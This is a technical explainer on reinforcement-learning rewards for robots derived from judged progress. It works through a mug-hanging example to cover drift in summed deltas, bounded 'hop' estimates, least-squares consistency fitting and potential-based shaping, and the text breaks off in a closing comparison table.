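# Recovering absolute task success when rewards come from judged progress

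## What is a judged-progress reward, and what does it leave out?

A judged-progress reward is a training signal for a learning agent, most often a robot. It comes from a model that looks at the scene at two moments and estimates whether the task has moved forward between them. Interest in such models has grown because the older ways of scoring a robot take a lot of human labor. Either a person labels every attempt, or an engineer writes a scoring formula for each task and tunes it by trial and error. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained models for some part of this evaluation. However, judgments of progress describe only change, so even accurate ones don't establish how far along the task is or whether it is finished.

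### Reinforcement learning, with a mug

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to act by trial and feedback. An agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, the surroundings change, and the agent observes them again. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy, which today is usually a neural network. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

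For example, a robot arm might be given the instruction "put the mug on the rack". The mug stands on a counter next to a rack with pegs. A camera supplies the observations, and the actions are small movements of the gripper. A rollout is one recorded attempt by the policy, and it ends when the mug hangs from a peg or time runs out.

Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after successive actions, training tries to raise the return,

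G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A policy that hangs the mug slightly sooner therefore scores slightly better. At γ = 0 only the very next reward would count, and the robot would have no reason to reach for a mug that pays off many steps later.

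The designer can specify the goal only through the reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) states that the policy that collects the most reward must also achieve the real objective. For the mug, the obvious reward is 1 when it hangs on the rack and 0 at every other moment. In a simulator, a line of code can check this because the program holds the mug's position. On a real counter, somebody or something has to look. The usual candidate is now a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video and text, and answers in text. It can be given a picture of the counter, the instruction, and a question about how the task is going.

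### Scores, deltas and verdicts

How the task is going can mean several things, and a made-up scale for the mug helps to keep them apart.

| Progress | State of the mug |
|---|---|
| 0 | on the counter, gripper empty |
| 0.2 | handle in the gripper |
| 0.4 | lifted clear of the counter |
| 0.5 | above the rack |
| 0.6 | handle lined up with a peg |
| 0.9 | handle on the peg, gripper still closed |
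| 1.0 | hanging by itself, gripper open and withdrawn |

A *progress score* estimates how much of the task is done in a single state, from 0 to 1. A good model would return 0.6 for a picture of the mug lined up with the peg. A *progress delta* estimates the signed change in progress from one observation to another. It is +0.4 from gripping the mug to lining it up, and −0.4 if the two pictures are swapped. A *success verdict* is a yes or no, or a probability, on whether the task is complete, and for the lined-up mug it is no.

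Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a single number from a reward model may represent progress, likelihood of success, similarity to the goal or distance from it. For example, when the handle is on the peg but the gripper is still closed, the progress score should be 0.9, but the probability that the task is complete should be close to 0.

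Some systems produce more than one of these outputs. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAC, a model that takes two images and a task description and returns a signed number for the change in progress, which serves as the reward. Under a separate prompt, VLAC returns 1 or 0 for whether the robot has completed its task. The designers evidently did not expect the progress changes to show whether the task was complete.

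To compare estimators (models that output scores or deltas), the evaluation toolkit in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) converts each pair of successive scores into a delta, d = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. Recovering the scores from the deltas also requires the starting score, which the deltas don't include.

### Why designers ask for deltas

One reason is that deltas are dense, with one for every step or every few steps. A reward given only when the mug hangs teaches an untrained policy almost nothing, because nearly all its early rollouts earn 0. A rollout that dropped the mug at the last moment also earns the same reward as one that never touched it. Zhang and colleagues add that a terminal signal doesn't show whether a particular action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work, and that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

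Lee and colleagues tested part of this in simulation. They trained a VLM to predict one of three rewards from the video of a whole attempt: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five grades. On three manipulation tasks, policies trained on either progress reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's own success signal. Policies trained on the VLM's success predictions did clearly worse. This is evidence for graded feedback, but only indirect evidence for deltas, because each reward covered an entire attempt. The simulator's success signal was also yes-or-no and worked well, so the poor results came from the VLM's difficulty learning to predict success from video rather than from the yes-or-no format.

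The other reason is that comparing is often easier than rating. It is hard to decide whether a gripped mug is 0.2 or 0.3 of the way to the rack, but almost anyone can see that a gripped mug is further along than an untouched one. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people label pairs of moments in towel-folding videos as progressing, regressing or stagnant. An annotator labeled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking where each subtask began and ended. Since the slower task was marking boundaries rather than rating progress from 0 to 1, these figures do not directly compare pairs with ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) offers a closer test, though outside robotics. People who chose the better of two image-caption matches worked faster on average, and agreed with one another more, than people who scored each match directly.

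Comparison also removes the need for a common scale. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of states, with both states in a pair taken from the same attempt. The estimator only has to classify one state as ahead of or behind the other, so it could get every pair right even if a score of 0.6 had no fixed meaning.

### The missing constant

Suppose an estimator compares successive pictures from one rollout and correctly returns progress changes of +0.2, +0.3 and +0.1. The rollout could have started at 0, with the mug on the counter, and passed through 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.6 as the robot gripped the mug, carried it over the rack, lined it up with a peg and stopped. It could also have started at 0.4, with the mug already in the raised gripper, and passed through 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.0, with the mug hanging. The changes total +0.6 in both cases, but only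 the second rollout finishes the task.

The algebra is short. Write Φ(s) for the true progress in state s. Each delta is a difference of two such values, and in the sum every intermediate value cancels:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Adding the same constant to every Φ leaves the deltas unchanged, so they determine the shape of the progress curve but not its height. Progress must stay between 0 and 1, which narrows the possible heights somewhat. For example, a rollout that climbs by 0.6 must have started between 0 and 0.4. These limits determine the height exactly only when the curve covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the start or end value must be known from another source.

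Coarser judgments leave out more information. Under the three labels that Mao and colleagues use, both mug rollouts become +1, +1, +1. These rewards leave out how much progress a unit represents, as well as the zero point. Placing the progress curve on an absolute scale therefore requires a known start, a known end and an assumption about the size of each step.

Some estimators report change relative to what remains. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity a hop. For a forward step, the hop is the progress delta divided by the distance left to the goal. For a backward step, it is the delta divided by the distance already covered. Final progress still depends on the unknown starting point. On a path that only moves forward, a hop of H multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − H. The rollout from 0 to 0.6 has hops of 0.2, 0.375 and 0.2, which multiply the remaining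 distance by 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.4. From a start at 0, that leaves 0.4 to go. From a start at 0.4, the same hops leave 0.24, so progress is 0.76. A hop of exactly 1 would mean reaching the goal from any start, but an estimator can return it correctly only if it has some specification of the goal to compare against. When Zhai and colleagues rebuild a progress curve from VLAC's outputs for evaluation, they set the first value to 0 by hand.

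Discounting does not bring the constant back. In *Grana* (2026), the reward for a block of H actions is the discounted sum of differences in a learned progress score P:

r = Σ γʲ [P(sₜ₊ⱼ₊₁) − P(sₜ₊ⱼ)], for j from 0 to H − 1.

The constant cancels inside each bracket before the discount applies. The model behind this reward outputs a level for each state, but the reward leaves it out.

How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. If every rollout begins with the mug on the counter and γ = 1, the return is final progress minus the same starting value each time. Ranking rollouts by return is then the same as ranking them by final progress, and a policy can learn from the deltas without anyone knowing the starting value. When the starting states vary, the two rankings can differ. A program that uses total delta to pick rollouts for the robot to imitate would rate the two mug rollouts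 equally, although one of them leaves the mug in the gripper. Deltas alone are also not enough to decide that an attempt is over or to count how many attempts succeeded.

### Drift and the missing finish

One problem with summing judged changes in progress is drift, a growing gap between the sum and true progress. If each comparison overestimates progress by 0.02, the sum is 0.4 too high after twenty comparisons, and a mug whose true progress is 0.6 gets the same score of 1.0 as a mug that is hanging. Drift comes from errors in the judgments, so a more accurate estimator reduces it.

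The other is the lack of a finish criterion, which remains a problem even when every comparison is accurate. If the robot lines the handle up with the peg and then freezes, every further comparison correctly gives 0. The same happens if it hangs the mug, lets go and waits, so the zeros can't distinguish a stalled task from a finished one. The failure detector in *Robometer* (2026) treats a progress curve that levels off or oscillates short of success as a sign of failure. It can do so because the underlying model outputs both a level of progress and a success prediction.

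If the start is known to be 0 and each delta is an exact share of the whole task, a total of 1.0 means the task is finished. But assigning those shares requires someone to have already decided what the whole task is. For example, giving +0.3 to the move that puts the handle on the peg and reserving 0.1 for the release presupposes that the gripper must let go before the task counts as done. A judgment of direction alone, ahead or behind, doesn't include that decision.

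Fixing the start at 0 determines the constant but does not reduce drift. A more accurate estimator reduces drift, but the constant still has to be set separately.

The missing information can come from several sources. One is a potential, a number attached to each state whose change serves as the reward. A potential makes all comparisons consistent with one another, while Ji and colleagues note that separately scored pairs are generally inconsistent. It gives an absolute reading once its endpoints are fixed, and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) sets them to 0 at the start of an episode and 1 at completion. A success detector can supply the final value. Mao and colleagues add an output that predicts completion, set progress to 1.0 where it fires, and reconstruct the earlier values from there. A goal image shows the finished state, and Tan and colleagues compare each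 observation with both the start, where progress is 0, and the goal, where it is 1. A reference demonstration also shows the route between them, and *RARM* (2026) turns one successful demonstration into a dense reward. Memory of the episode can also supply missing information. If the instruction is to hang three mugs one after another, the robot's reach for the second can look almost the same as its reach for the third, so an estimator needs a record of what has already happened to tell them apart.

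## Why do summed progress judgments drift?

The drift in a sum of judged changes has two parts, which grow at different rates. Write each delta as the true change in progress plus an error. Suppose the errors average b, the bias, scatter around that average with standard deviation s, and are independent of one another. After n comparisons the bias has grown to nb. The scatter grows more slowly, to s√n, because errors that are too high partly offset errors that are too low. With s = 0.02 and b = 0.002:

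| Comparisons, n | Scatter, s√n | Bias, nb |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

After 400 comparisons, the total is typically 0.8 too high, give or take 0.4, on a scale that ends at 1. A chain that long isn't unusual, since Zhai and colleagues set neighboring frames about 0.2 seconds apart when they built VLAC's training pairs, and at that spacing 400 comparisons cover 80 seconds. A task that takes 400 steps advances by only 0.0025 per step on average, so a bias of 0.002 is nearly as large as the change the estimator has to detect. The accumulated bias overtakes the scatter at n = (s/b)² comparisons, where s is the scatter and b the bias of a single comparison. Here that is 100 comparisons, and beyond that point reducing the noise helps much less than removing the bias.

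Assuming that the errors are independent is fairly optimistic. Neighboring frames look alike, so a shadow that makes the mug seem closer to the peg will probably do so in the next comparison too. If all 400 errors were identical, the scatter would grow to ns = 8 instead of 0.4. Errors can also cancel. If each delta is the difference between two values of a single state score, misreading a state adds to one delta what it subtracts from the next.

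Robot control has a similar problem. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) analyzes policies that output a block of k movements at once. The worst-case error of the block grows in proportion to k if each movement is an offset from the previous one, but stays constant if each is an offset from the start of the block. On real robots, offsets from the start of the block did better on every task.

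### What the measurements show

Data on s and b are scarce, partly because there is no agreed true value to compare judgments with. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* labels stretches of robot video only as rising or falling, because exact completion percentages lack a consistent ground truth across tasks. Such tests measure how often a judgment has the wrong sign, but not how large its error is.

Evaluators often get the sign of progress wrong. Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and checked the predicted direction of progress second by second. When the task state rose, the median evaluator built for robotics predicted a fall 25% of the time. These errors don't average out, because a sign error during a rise can only lower the total, which biases it downward. Suppose the reward is +1 for a predicted rise and −1 for a predicted fall. If the task state rises 100 times in a row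 and the evaluator misreads 25 of those rises as falls, the total is 50 instead of 100.

General-purpose VLMs showed the opposite bias. Liang and colleagues gave seven of them pairs of frames and required an answer of +1 if progress had risen or −1 if it had fallen. When the pairs came from camera views that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven still answered +1 in 55–99% of cases. Progress had risen in most of these pairs, so the answers were often correct, but nothing in the frames supported them. A sum of such answers would keep rising even if the robot stalled out of view. When the same VLMs scored all the frames of a video in one query, their progress curves stayed almost flat on these views.

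VLMs can also score motion as progress. On 922 transitions, the robot's record of completed actions advanced but the state of the task did not. The three best VLMs in the pair test predicted a rise in progress on these transitions 9 to 10 percentage points more often than on transitions where neither the record nor the state changed.

As a result, the endpoint of a summed curve can be nearly useless. Liang and colleagues ranked attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. With the 8-billion-parameter VLAC, whose score accumulates signed judgments, 40% of the kept attempts were complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. With Robometer, which scores levels of progress, all of the kept attempts were complete. The two models differ in training data as well as in output, so the gap can't be attributed to summation alone.

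### VLAC's labels and its recursion

VLAC learns from videos of successful, efficient attempts, on the assumption that progress increases with time. For frames i and i + Δt of a video with T frames, the training label is

c = Δt / (T − i),

the time gap divided by the time remaining. In a 100-frame video, the step from frame 60 to frame 70 gets 10/40 = 0.25, because it covers a quarter of what was left.

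These labels can't simply be added. If a video consists of ten equal steps, their labels are 1/10, 1/9, 1/8 and so on up to 1, and they sum to 2.93. Cutting the same video into 100 steps gives 5.19. To recover a progress curve, Zhai and colleagues use a recursion that starts from v₀ = 0:

vᵢ = vᵢ₋₁ + c(1 − vᵢ₋₁).

Each judgment c is the fraction of the remaining distance that a step covers. At v = 0.6, a judgment of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which gives 0.7. With exact labels, the recursion returns i/T at every frame, however finely the video is divided. But during reinforcement learning, the policy receives c itself as the reward. If VLAC reproduced its labels exactly, the reward for the last of the ten steps would be ten times the reward for the first.

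Backward steps are more sensitive to earlier errors. The label for going from frame 90 back to frame 10 is −80/10 = −8. If the running value is correctly 0.9, the recursion gives 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is right. But if earlier errors have left the running value at 0.5, the same label gives 0.5 − 8 × 0.5 = −3.5, which is possible because the formula has no lower bound.

The opposite problem occurs at the top of the scale. Once v reaches exactly 1, the factor 1 − v is zero, so no later judgment can change v. The curve would stay at 1 even if the mug fell off the rack.

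### Hops keep the total within bounds

Tan and colleagues designed the hop because accumulated deltas can leave the range from 0 to 1. With p for the progress before a step and q for the progress after it, the definition reads:

- forward: H = (q − p) / (1 − p)
- backward: H = (q − p) / p

Going from 0.6 to 0.9 is a hop of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and going back is a hop of −0.3/0.9 = −0.33. Since no step can cover more than the whole distance ahead or behind, H always lies between −1 and 1. To rebuild progress, the method reverses the formula. If G is the current estimate, the next one is

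- G + H(1 − G), if H ≥ 0
- G + HG, if H < 0

Induction shows that the estimate stays between 0 and 1. It starts at 0. Suppose the current estimate, G, is between 0 and 1. A forward hop changes it to G + H(1 − G) = H × 1 + (1 − H) × G. This is a weighted average of 1 and G, so it lies between G and 1. A backward hop changes it to G(1 + H), which lies between 0 and G because 1 + H is between 0 and 1.

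The proof requires only that each H lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't require any hop to be correct, so it would also hold if the H values were random numbers in that range.

If a robot stands still at the start of the task while the estimator returns +0.01 at every step, each hop leaves 0.99 of the remaining distance. After 300 steps, or one minute at 0.2 seconds per step, 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049 of the distance is left and the estimate is 0.95. Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the motionless robot would pass on this estimate alone. Their full system keeps the estimate lower by averaging it with direct comparisons to the start and the goal. With the bound, the drift follows a curve that flattens as it approaches 1, instead of a straight line that runs past 1.

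Unbiased noise causes drift here too. Suppose the robot is still motionless and the estimator returns +0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability. A positive hop adds 0.02(1 − G) to the estimate G, and a negative one subtracts 0.02G. The additions are larger than the subtractions when G is below 0.5 and smaller when it is above, so the estimate tends to drift toward 0.5. Starting from 0, it averages 0.43 after 100 steps. If the mug is hanging safely on the rack and the estimate starts at 1, the average falls to 0.57 over the same period. With plain deltas, this noise would not change the average.

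Unlike a plain delta, a correct hop shrinks an old error. Suppose true progress is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.5. If the robot advances to 0.9, a hop of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.75 and the error falls from 0.3 to 0.15. However, small hops shrink old errors only slightly, and each new judgment can add an error of its own.

Tan and colleagues found that policies trained with the step-by-step estimate alone averaged 70.0% success on three real-world tasks, compared with 85.0% for the averaged estimate. They attribute the lower success rate to drift over long attempts. Drift is a plausible cause, but it evidently wasn't the only weakness that averaging reduced, because the start comparison alone gave 65.7% and the goal comparison alone 62.5%, and neither chains judgments.

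### Judgments that do not cancel

If lining the mug up with a peg is worth +0.1, moving it back should be worth −0.1. But an estimator that judges each comparison separately might return, for example, +0.12 for the move forward and −0.08 for the move back. Each round trip would then add 0.04 to the total, although the mug ends where it started.

This matters more than ordinary drift because a policy can learn to exploit it. From above the rack, hanging the mug is worth 0.5 in true progress, while thirteen laps of the loop earn a reward of 0.52. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive, since circling forever at γ = 0.99 is worth about 2.05. With exact deltas of +0.1 and −0.1, the same endless loop would be worth only 0.05.

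Exact hops also fail to cancel if the policy's reward is the raw hop. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 is a hop of +0.5, and returning is a hop of −0.11, so the round trip gains 0.39 even with a perfect estimator. In the first half of the scale the sign reverses, and moving from 0.1 to 0.2 and back loses 0.39. Tan and colleagues avoid this by converting hops back to progress before they compute the reward. With VLAC's labels, an exact round trip always loses a little. For example, going from frame 60 to 70 and back gives 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08. A policy can't gain reward from that loop if predictions are exact, but actual predictions may have errors that make it more rewarding.

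Zhai and colleagues tested for this kind of asymmetry by playing videos in both directions. For forward videos, they measured value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between predicted progress and frame order. For reversed videos, where predicted progress should fall, they used a matching score. On Bridge, a robot dataset that VLAC had trained on, the scores were 0.97 forward and 0.99 reversed. On EgoDex, a dataset of human hand videos that it had not trained on, a version trained without the Ego4D human videos scored 0.58 forward and −0.41 reversed, so its predicted progress tended to rise whichever way the video ran. With Ego4D added to the training data, the scores were 0.05 forward and 0.48 reversed, so the model now recognized backward motion better than forward motion. These results show that consistency on familiar data may not carry over to new data, but rank correlations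 don't measure the size of the imbalance, so they can't be used to work out how much reward a loop would add.

Some inconsistency may arise even when the judge perceives every state correctly. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, note that even one person can produce circular preferences by using several criteria. For example, a mug may be closer to the rack in one state and better aligned with the peg in another. If distance decides some comparisons and alignment decides others, the judge can rank state A above B, B above C, and C above A, and no single progress score can agree with all three judgments.

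### Longer gaps, zeros and mirrored pairs

The simplest way to reduce drift is to compare frames that are further apart. With 20 comparisons instead of 400, and the same error in each, the scatter falls from 0.4 to 0.09 and the bias from 0.8 to 0.04. Liang and colleagues' EVOLVE-VLA takes VLAC's deltas against milestone frames and accumulates them into a progress value. It uses this value both to reward the attempt and to decide when to end it.

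Whether the error per comparison stays the same has to be tested, since a large change may be easier to see but its size may be harder to judge. Ji and colleagues divide their benchmark pairs into small, medium and large changes so that accuracy can be checked at each scale. Longer gaps between frames also delay feedback. If the robot drops the mug and picks it up again between two frames, the delta is zero and the policy learns nothing about the drop.

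A second remedy is to teach the estimator to return zero when nothing has happened. When training VLAC, Zhai and colleagues set the label to 0 if two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels. Tan and colleagues add pairs with a hop of 0 where labeled progress changes by less than a small threshold. These zero labels discourage the estimator from giving the motionless robot a false +0.01 at each step.

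Pixel change is only a rough stand-in for task change. An arm waving beside the rack changes many pixels without advancing the task, while the last few millimeters that settle the handle on the peg may change very few. Slow movement is also a problem for both thresholds. If every step falls below the cutoff, the estimator learns to return zero from the labels, and the sum stays at zero while the mug travels the whole way. Longer gaps help because the accumulated movement eventually crosses the threshold.

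The third remedy is to train on both directions. For each sampled pair, Zhai and colleagues put four examples in the same training batch: a short step, a long step, and the reverse of each. This balances rises against falls, and the Bridge scores suggest it works well on familiar data. But it only encourages matching answers rather than guaranteeing them, which is how the EgoDex scores could diverge.

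A designer can make the forward and backward judgments cancel by asking for each comparison in both orders and taking half the difference. For the answers +0.12 and −0.08, that gives (0.12 + 0.08)/2 = 0.10. This doubles the number of queries, but it removes any bias toward answering "forward" regardless of the order. It doesn't remove bias that depends on the content of the frames, such as always favoring the picture in which the arm is nearer the rack. Judgments around a loop of three or more states may still not sum to zero, even though each forward and backward pair does.

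### Fitting one score to many comparisons

Longer loops call for a method that considers all the comparisons together. Jiang and colleagues developed one for ranking items such as films, now known as HodgeRank. Applied to a rollout, it would treat each state as a point and each comparison as a link between two points. Let Yᵢⱼ be the judged change from state i to state j. The method requires Yᵢⱼ = −Yⱼᵢ, which the half-difference guarantees. It then looks for a score s for each state that makes

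Σ wᵢⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢ − Yᵢⱼ)²

as small as possible, where the weight wᵢⱼ can reflect how many times someone compared the pair. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it is easy to compute.

Suppose the mug is gripped, then above the rack, then lined up with a peg, and the true progress of these states is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The estimator returns +0.3 for the first step, +0.2 for the second, and +0.2 for the direct comparison of the first state with the last. The two steps total 0.5 but the direct comparison gives 0.2, so going around the loop adds 0.3 instead of 0. The least-squares fit spreads this gap evenly and returns +0.2, +0.1 and +0.3. These values are consistent with one another, but the true changes are +0.3, +0.1 and +0.4. The fit corrects the second judgment and improves the third, but it makes the first one wrong because the gap doesn't show which judgments caused it.

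Independent errors average out as more pairs of states are compared. A rollout with 401 states has 80,200 possible pairs. If each judgment has an independent error of 0.02, fitting all of them leaves an error of about 0.0014 in the change from first state to last, compared with 0.4 for the plain sum. In practice the gain would be smaller, because judgments that share a frame will often share its errors. The gain also depends on which pairs the designer chooses. If the estimator compares only neighboring frames, the comparisons form no loops, so the fit has no inconsistencies to correct and returns the plain sum, including its drift.

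Jiang and colleagues use the disagreement left over after the fit to assess how reliable the ranking is. They separate disagreement within triangles from disagreement that appears only around longer loops. If nearly all the disagreement lies within triangles, the broad order is probably sound but the order of close neighbors is not. For the mug, that could mean trusting that "hanging" is ahead of "gripped" while doubting whether "lined up" is ahead of "above the rack".

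The certificate shows only that the judgments are consistent. An estimator that ignored the mug and based every delta on elapsed time would agree with itself around every loop, so the leftover would be zero, and the fitted score would climb steadily even while the robot did nothing. An error tied to a particular state, such as a reflection that makes the handle seem to touch the peg, also goes undetected if it affects every comparison with that state equally.

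As long as the fitted scores stay fixed, a policy can't earn reward by going in circles, because the score differences around any loop sum to zero. But the fit does not determine the missing constant, as Jiang and colleagues note. If the estimator compares states only within each rollout, each rollout has its own unknown constant, so scores from different rollouts can't be compared. Comparing a state from one rollout with a state from another puts both rollouts on a common scale, but one shared constant remains unknown.

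## What changes when the reward is the rise in an estimated chance of success?

A least-squares fit gives each state a single value after the estimator has judged many pairs. An estimator can also score states directly, for example by estimating from the current state of the counter the chance that the robot will eventually hang the mug. If the reward for each step is the rise in that estimate, the rewards around any loop sum to zero without any fitting, and most of the estimator's errors cancel.

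Write the estimate as P(s) = Φ(s) + e(s), where Φ is the correct value and e is the error in state s. Over T steps the rewards add up to

P(s_T) − P(s₀) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + e(s_T) − e(s₀).

When the rises are added up, the errors in every estimate except the first and last cancel. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.02, the total is off by about 0.02 × √2 = 0.03, whether the rollout has 25 steps or 400. With 400 separately judged pairs and the same standard deviation, the total was off by 0.4. A bias that is the same in every state also cancels.

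The total still includes the errors in the first and last estimates. If glare makes the last picture look as though the mug is hanging, that mistake enters the total in full. Individual rewards are no more accurate either, since each still has a scatter of about 0.03, much larger than the true advance of 0.0025 per step. Scoring a state is often harder than comparing two, so the error per state may be larger than the error per pair. Even with an error of 0.1 per state, the total would be off by only 0.14.

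Unlike a progress score, a chance of success depends on the policy controlling the arm. With the handle on the peg and the gripper still closed, progress is 0.9 for any policy, but the chance of success might be 0.97 for a skilled policy and 0.5 for a clumsy one. Once the attempt is over, the chance is 1 or 0. If the designer enters that outcome as the last value, the rewards total 1 − P(s₀) after a success and −P(s₀) after a failure. The total then shows whether the robot finished, but only because a person or some other source supplied the outcome.

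### The bicycle that went in circles

The theory behind such rewards grew out of cases where extra rewards had taught agents the wrong behavior. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

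Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short track. Each move has a reward of −1, entering the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. One move forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer instead gives the positions along the track the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in value to each reward, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

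Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method, potential-based shaping. To the original reward R it adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. They proved that a policy is the best one under R + F exactly when it is the best one under R. They also proved that no other kind of added reward carries this guarantee unless the designer knows something more about the task.

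The sum explains why. After discounting, step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, and after T steps what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The starting state is set before the first action, so every policy gets the same total. In the previous section, endlessly lining the mug up with a peg and moving it back gave a total of 0.05 at γ = 0.99, even with exact deltas. With the extra γ inside the reward, that loop and hovering above the rack forever both give −0.5.

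That γ amounts to a small charge for holding a position. At a potential of 0.8 and γ = 0.99, a step without movement costs 0.008. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the charge can be larger than a real gain. A rise of δ from potential Φ earns a negative reward whenever

δ < Φ(1 − γ)/γ.

A robot that needs 400 steps and advances 0.0025 per step crosses this threshold at a potential of about 0.25. For the remaining three-quarters of the task, every correct step earns a slightly negative reward. The best policy doesn't change, but an untrained one may learn to avoid the steps it needs. If 1 is subtracted from every potential, small gains earn a positive reward, but so do standing still and slipping back a little. Müller and Kudenko show that a continuous potential can't avoid both faults.

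If the potential Φ(s) is the return that the best possible policy would collect from s, then the best actions earn 0 on average and all others earn less, so the learner no longer has to look ahead. When the original reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, that return is the highest achievable chance of success. This is the theoretical argument for using an estimated chance of success as the potential. But even a perfect potential does not guarantee quick learning. Müller and Kudenko tested one on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the other. The learner converged quickly when its initial estimates of each action's value were 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were all −1 or all +1.

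### Where the attempt stops

When a robot's attempt ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the total. It depends on where the robot stopped, so it can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

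The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an attempt stops, even if it stops because time ran out. That state keeps its usual potential in attempts that pass through it. If time runs out soon after the robot has lined the mug up with a peg, the last shaping reward is −0.6, which cancels the credit for getting that far. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) in every attempt, whatever its length. Setting the last shaping reward to 0 instead doesn't work, because the total would then depend on the potential of the state just before the end.

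After 100 steps at γ = 0.98, the discount that Tan and colleagues used on real robots, the leftover term has shrunk to 13% of the final potential. A success reward that arrives at step 100 has shrunk by nearly the same factor, so the leftover term is still large compared with that reward, even in long attempts.

### Why a success reward is still needed

The drawback of this guarantee is that if shaping adds the same total to every policy, shaping alone gives the robot no reason to prefer any of them. A robot that hangs the mug and a robot that drops it on the floor both receive a total shaping reward of −Φ(s₀). Müller and Kudenko conclude in their 2025 analysis that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward.

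Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows the same limit in another way. Many learning algorithms estimate how much return each action will bring and update those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are set to the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about where success lies, and experience can correct it only if that experience includes a reward for success itself.

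If success earns a reward of 1 and the final potential is 0, the last reward is 1 − Φ(s) after a success and −Φ(s) after a failure, where s is the last state before the end. Setting the final chance of success to the true outcome, 1 or 0, gives the same result. The outcome can come from a simulator, a person or a separate detector. Tan and colleagues instead take it from the progress estimate itself, giving a reward of 1 once the estimate reaches 0.95. Their guarantee therefore applies to the goal of reaching an estimate of 0.95, which matches the real goal only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

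### Does rewarding progress encourage stalling?

Tan and colleagues chose potential-based shaping because they believe plain increments, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), teach a robot to stall. Their argument starts from the discounted sum of such increments over an endless attempt:

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on add up to 1, so apart from the fixed first term, the robot maximizes a weighted average of its progress over time, with earlier moments counting more. They conclude from this that the robot does best to reach a high-progress state quickly and stay there instead of completing the task.

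The formula is correct, but the conclusion needs another assumption, because without risk, plain increments favor finishing the task soon. A finished task has a progress of 1, which is higher than in any state where the robot could stall. If the robot can move safely from 0.8 to 1.0, finishing earns 0.2 and waiting earns 0. Ending the attempt at that point loses nothing, because the final increment equals what staying at 1 forever would add to the average.

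Risk changes the answer. Suppose the mug is at 0.8, and an attempt to finish either succeeds or knocks the mug down to 0.3 for good, with equal odds. Ignoring discounting, the choices compare as follows:

| Reward | Wait at 0.8 | Try to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Plain increments | 0 | −0.15 |
| Success reward of 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Success reward and plain increments | 0 | 0.35 |
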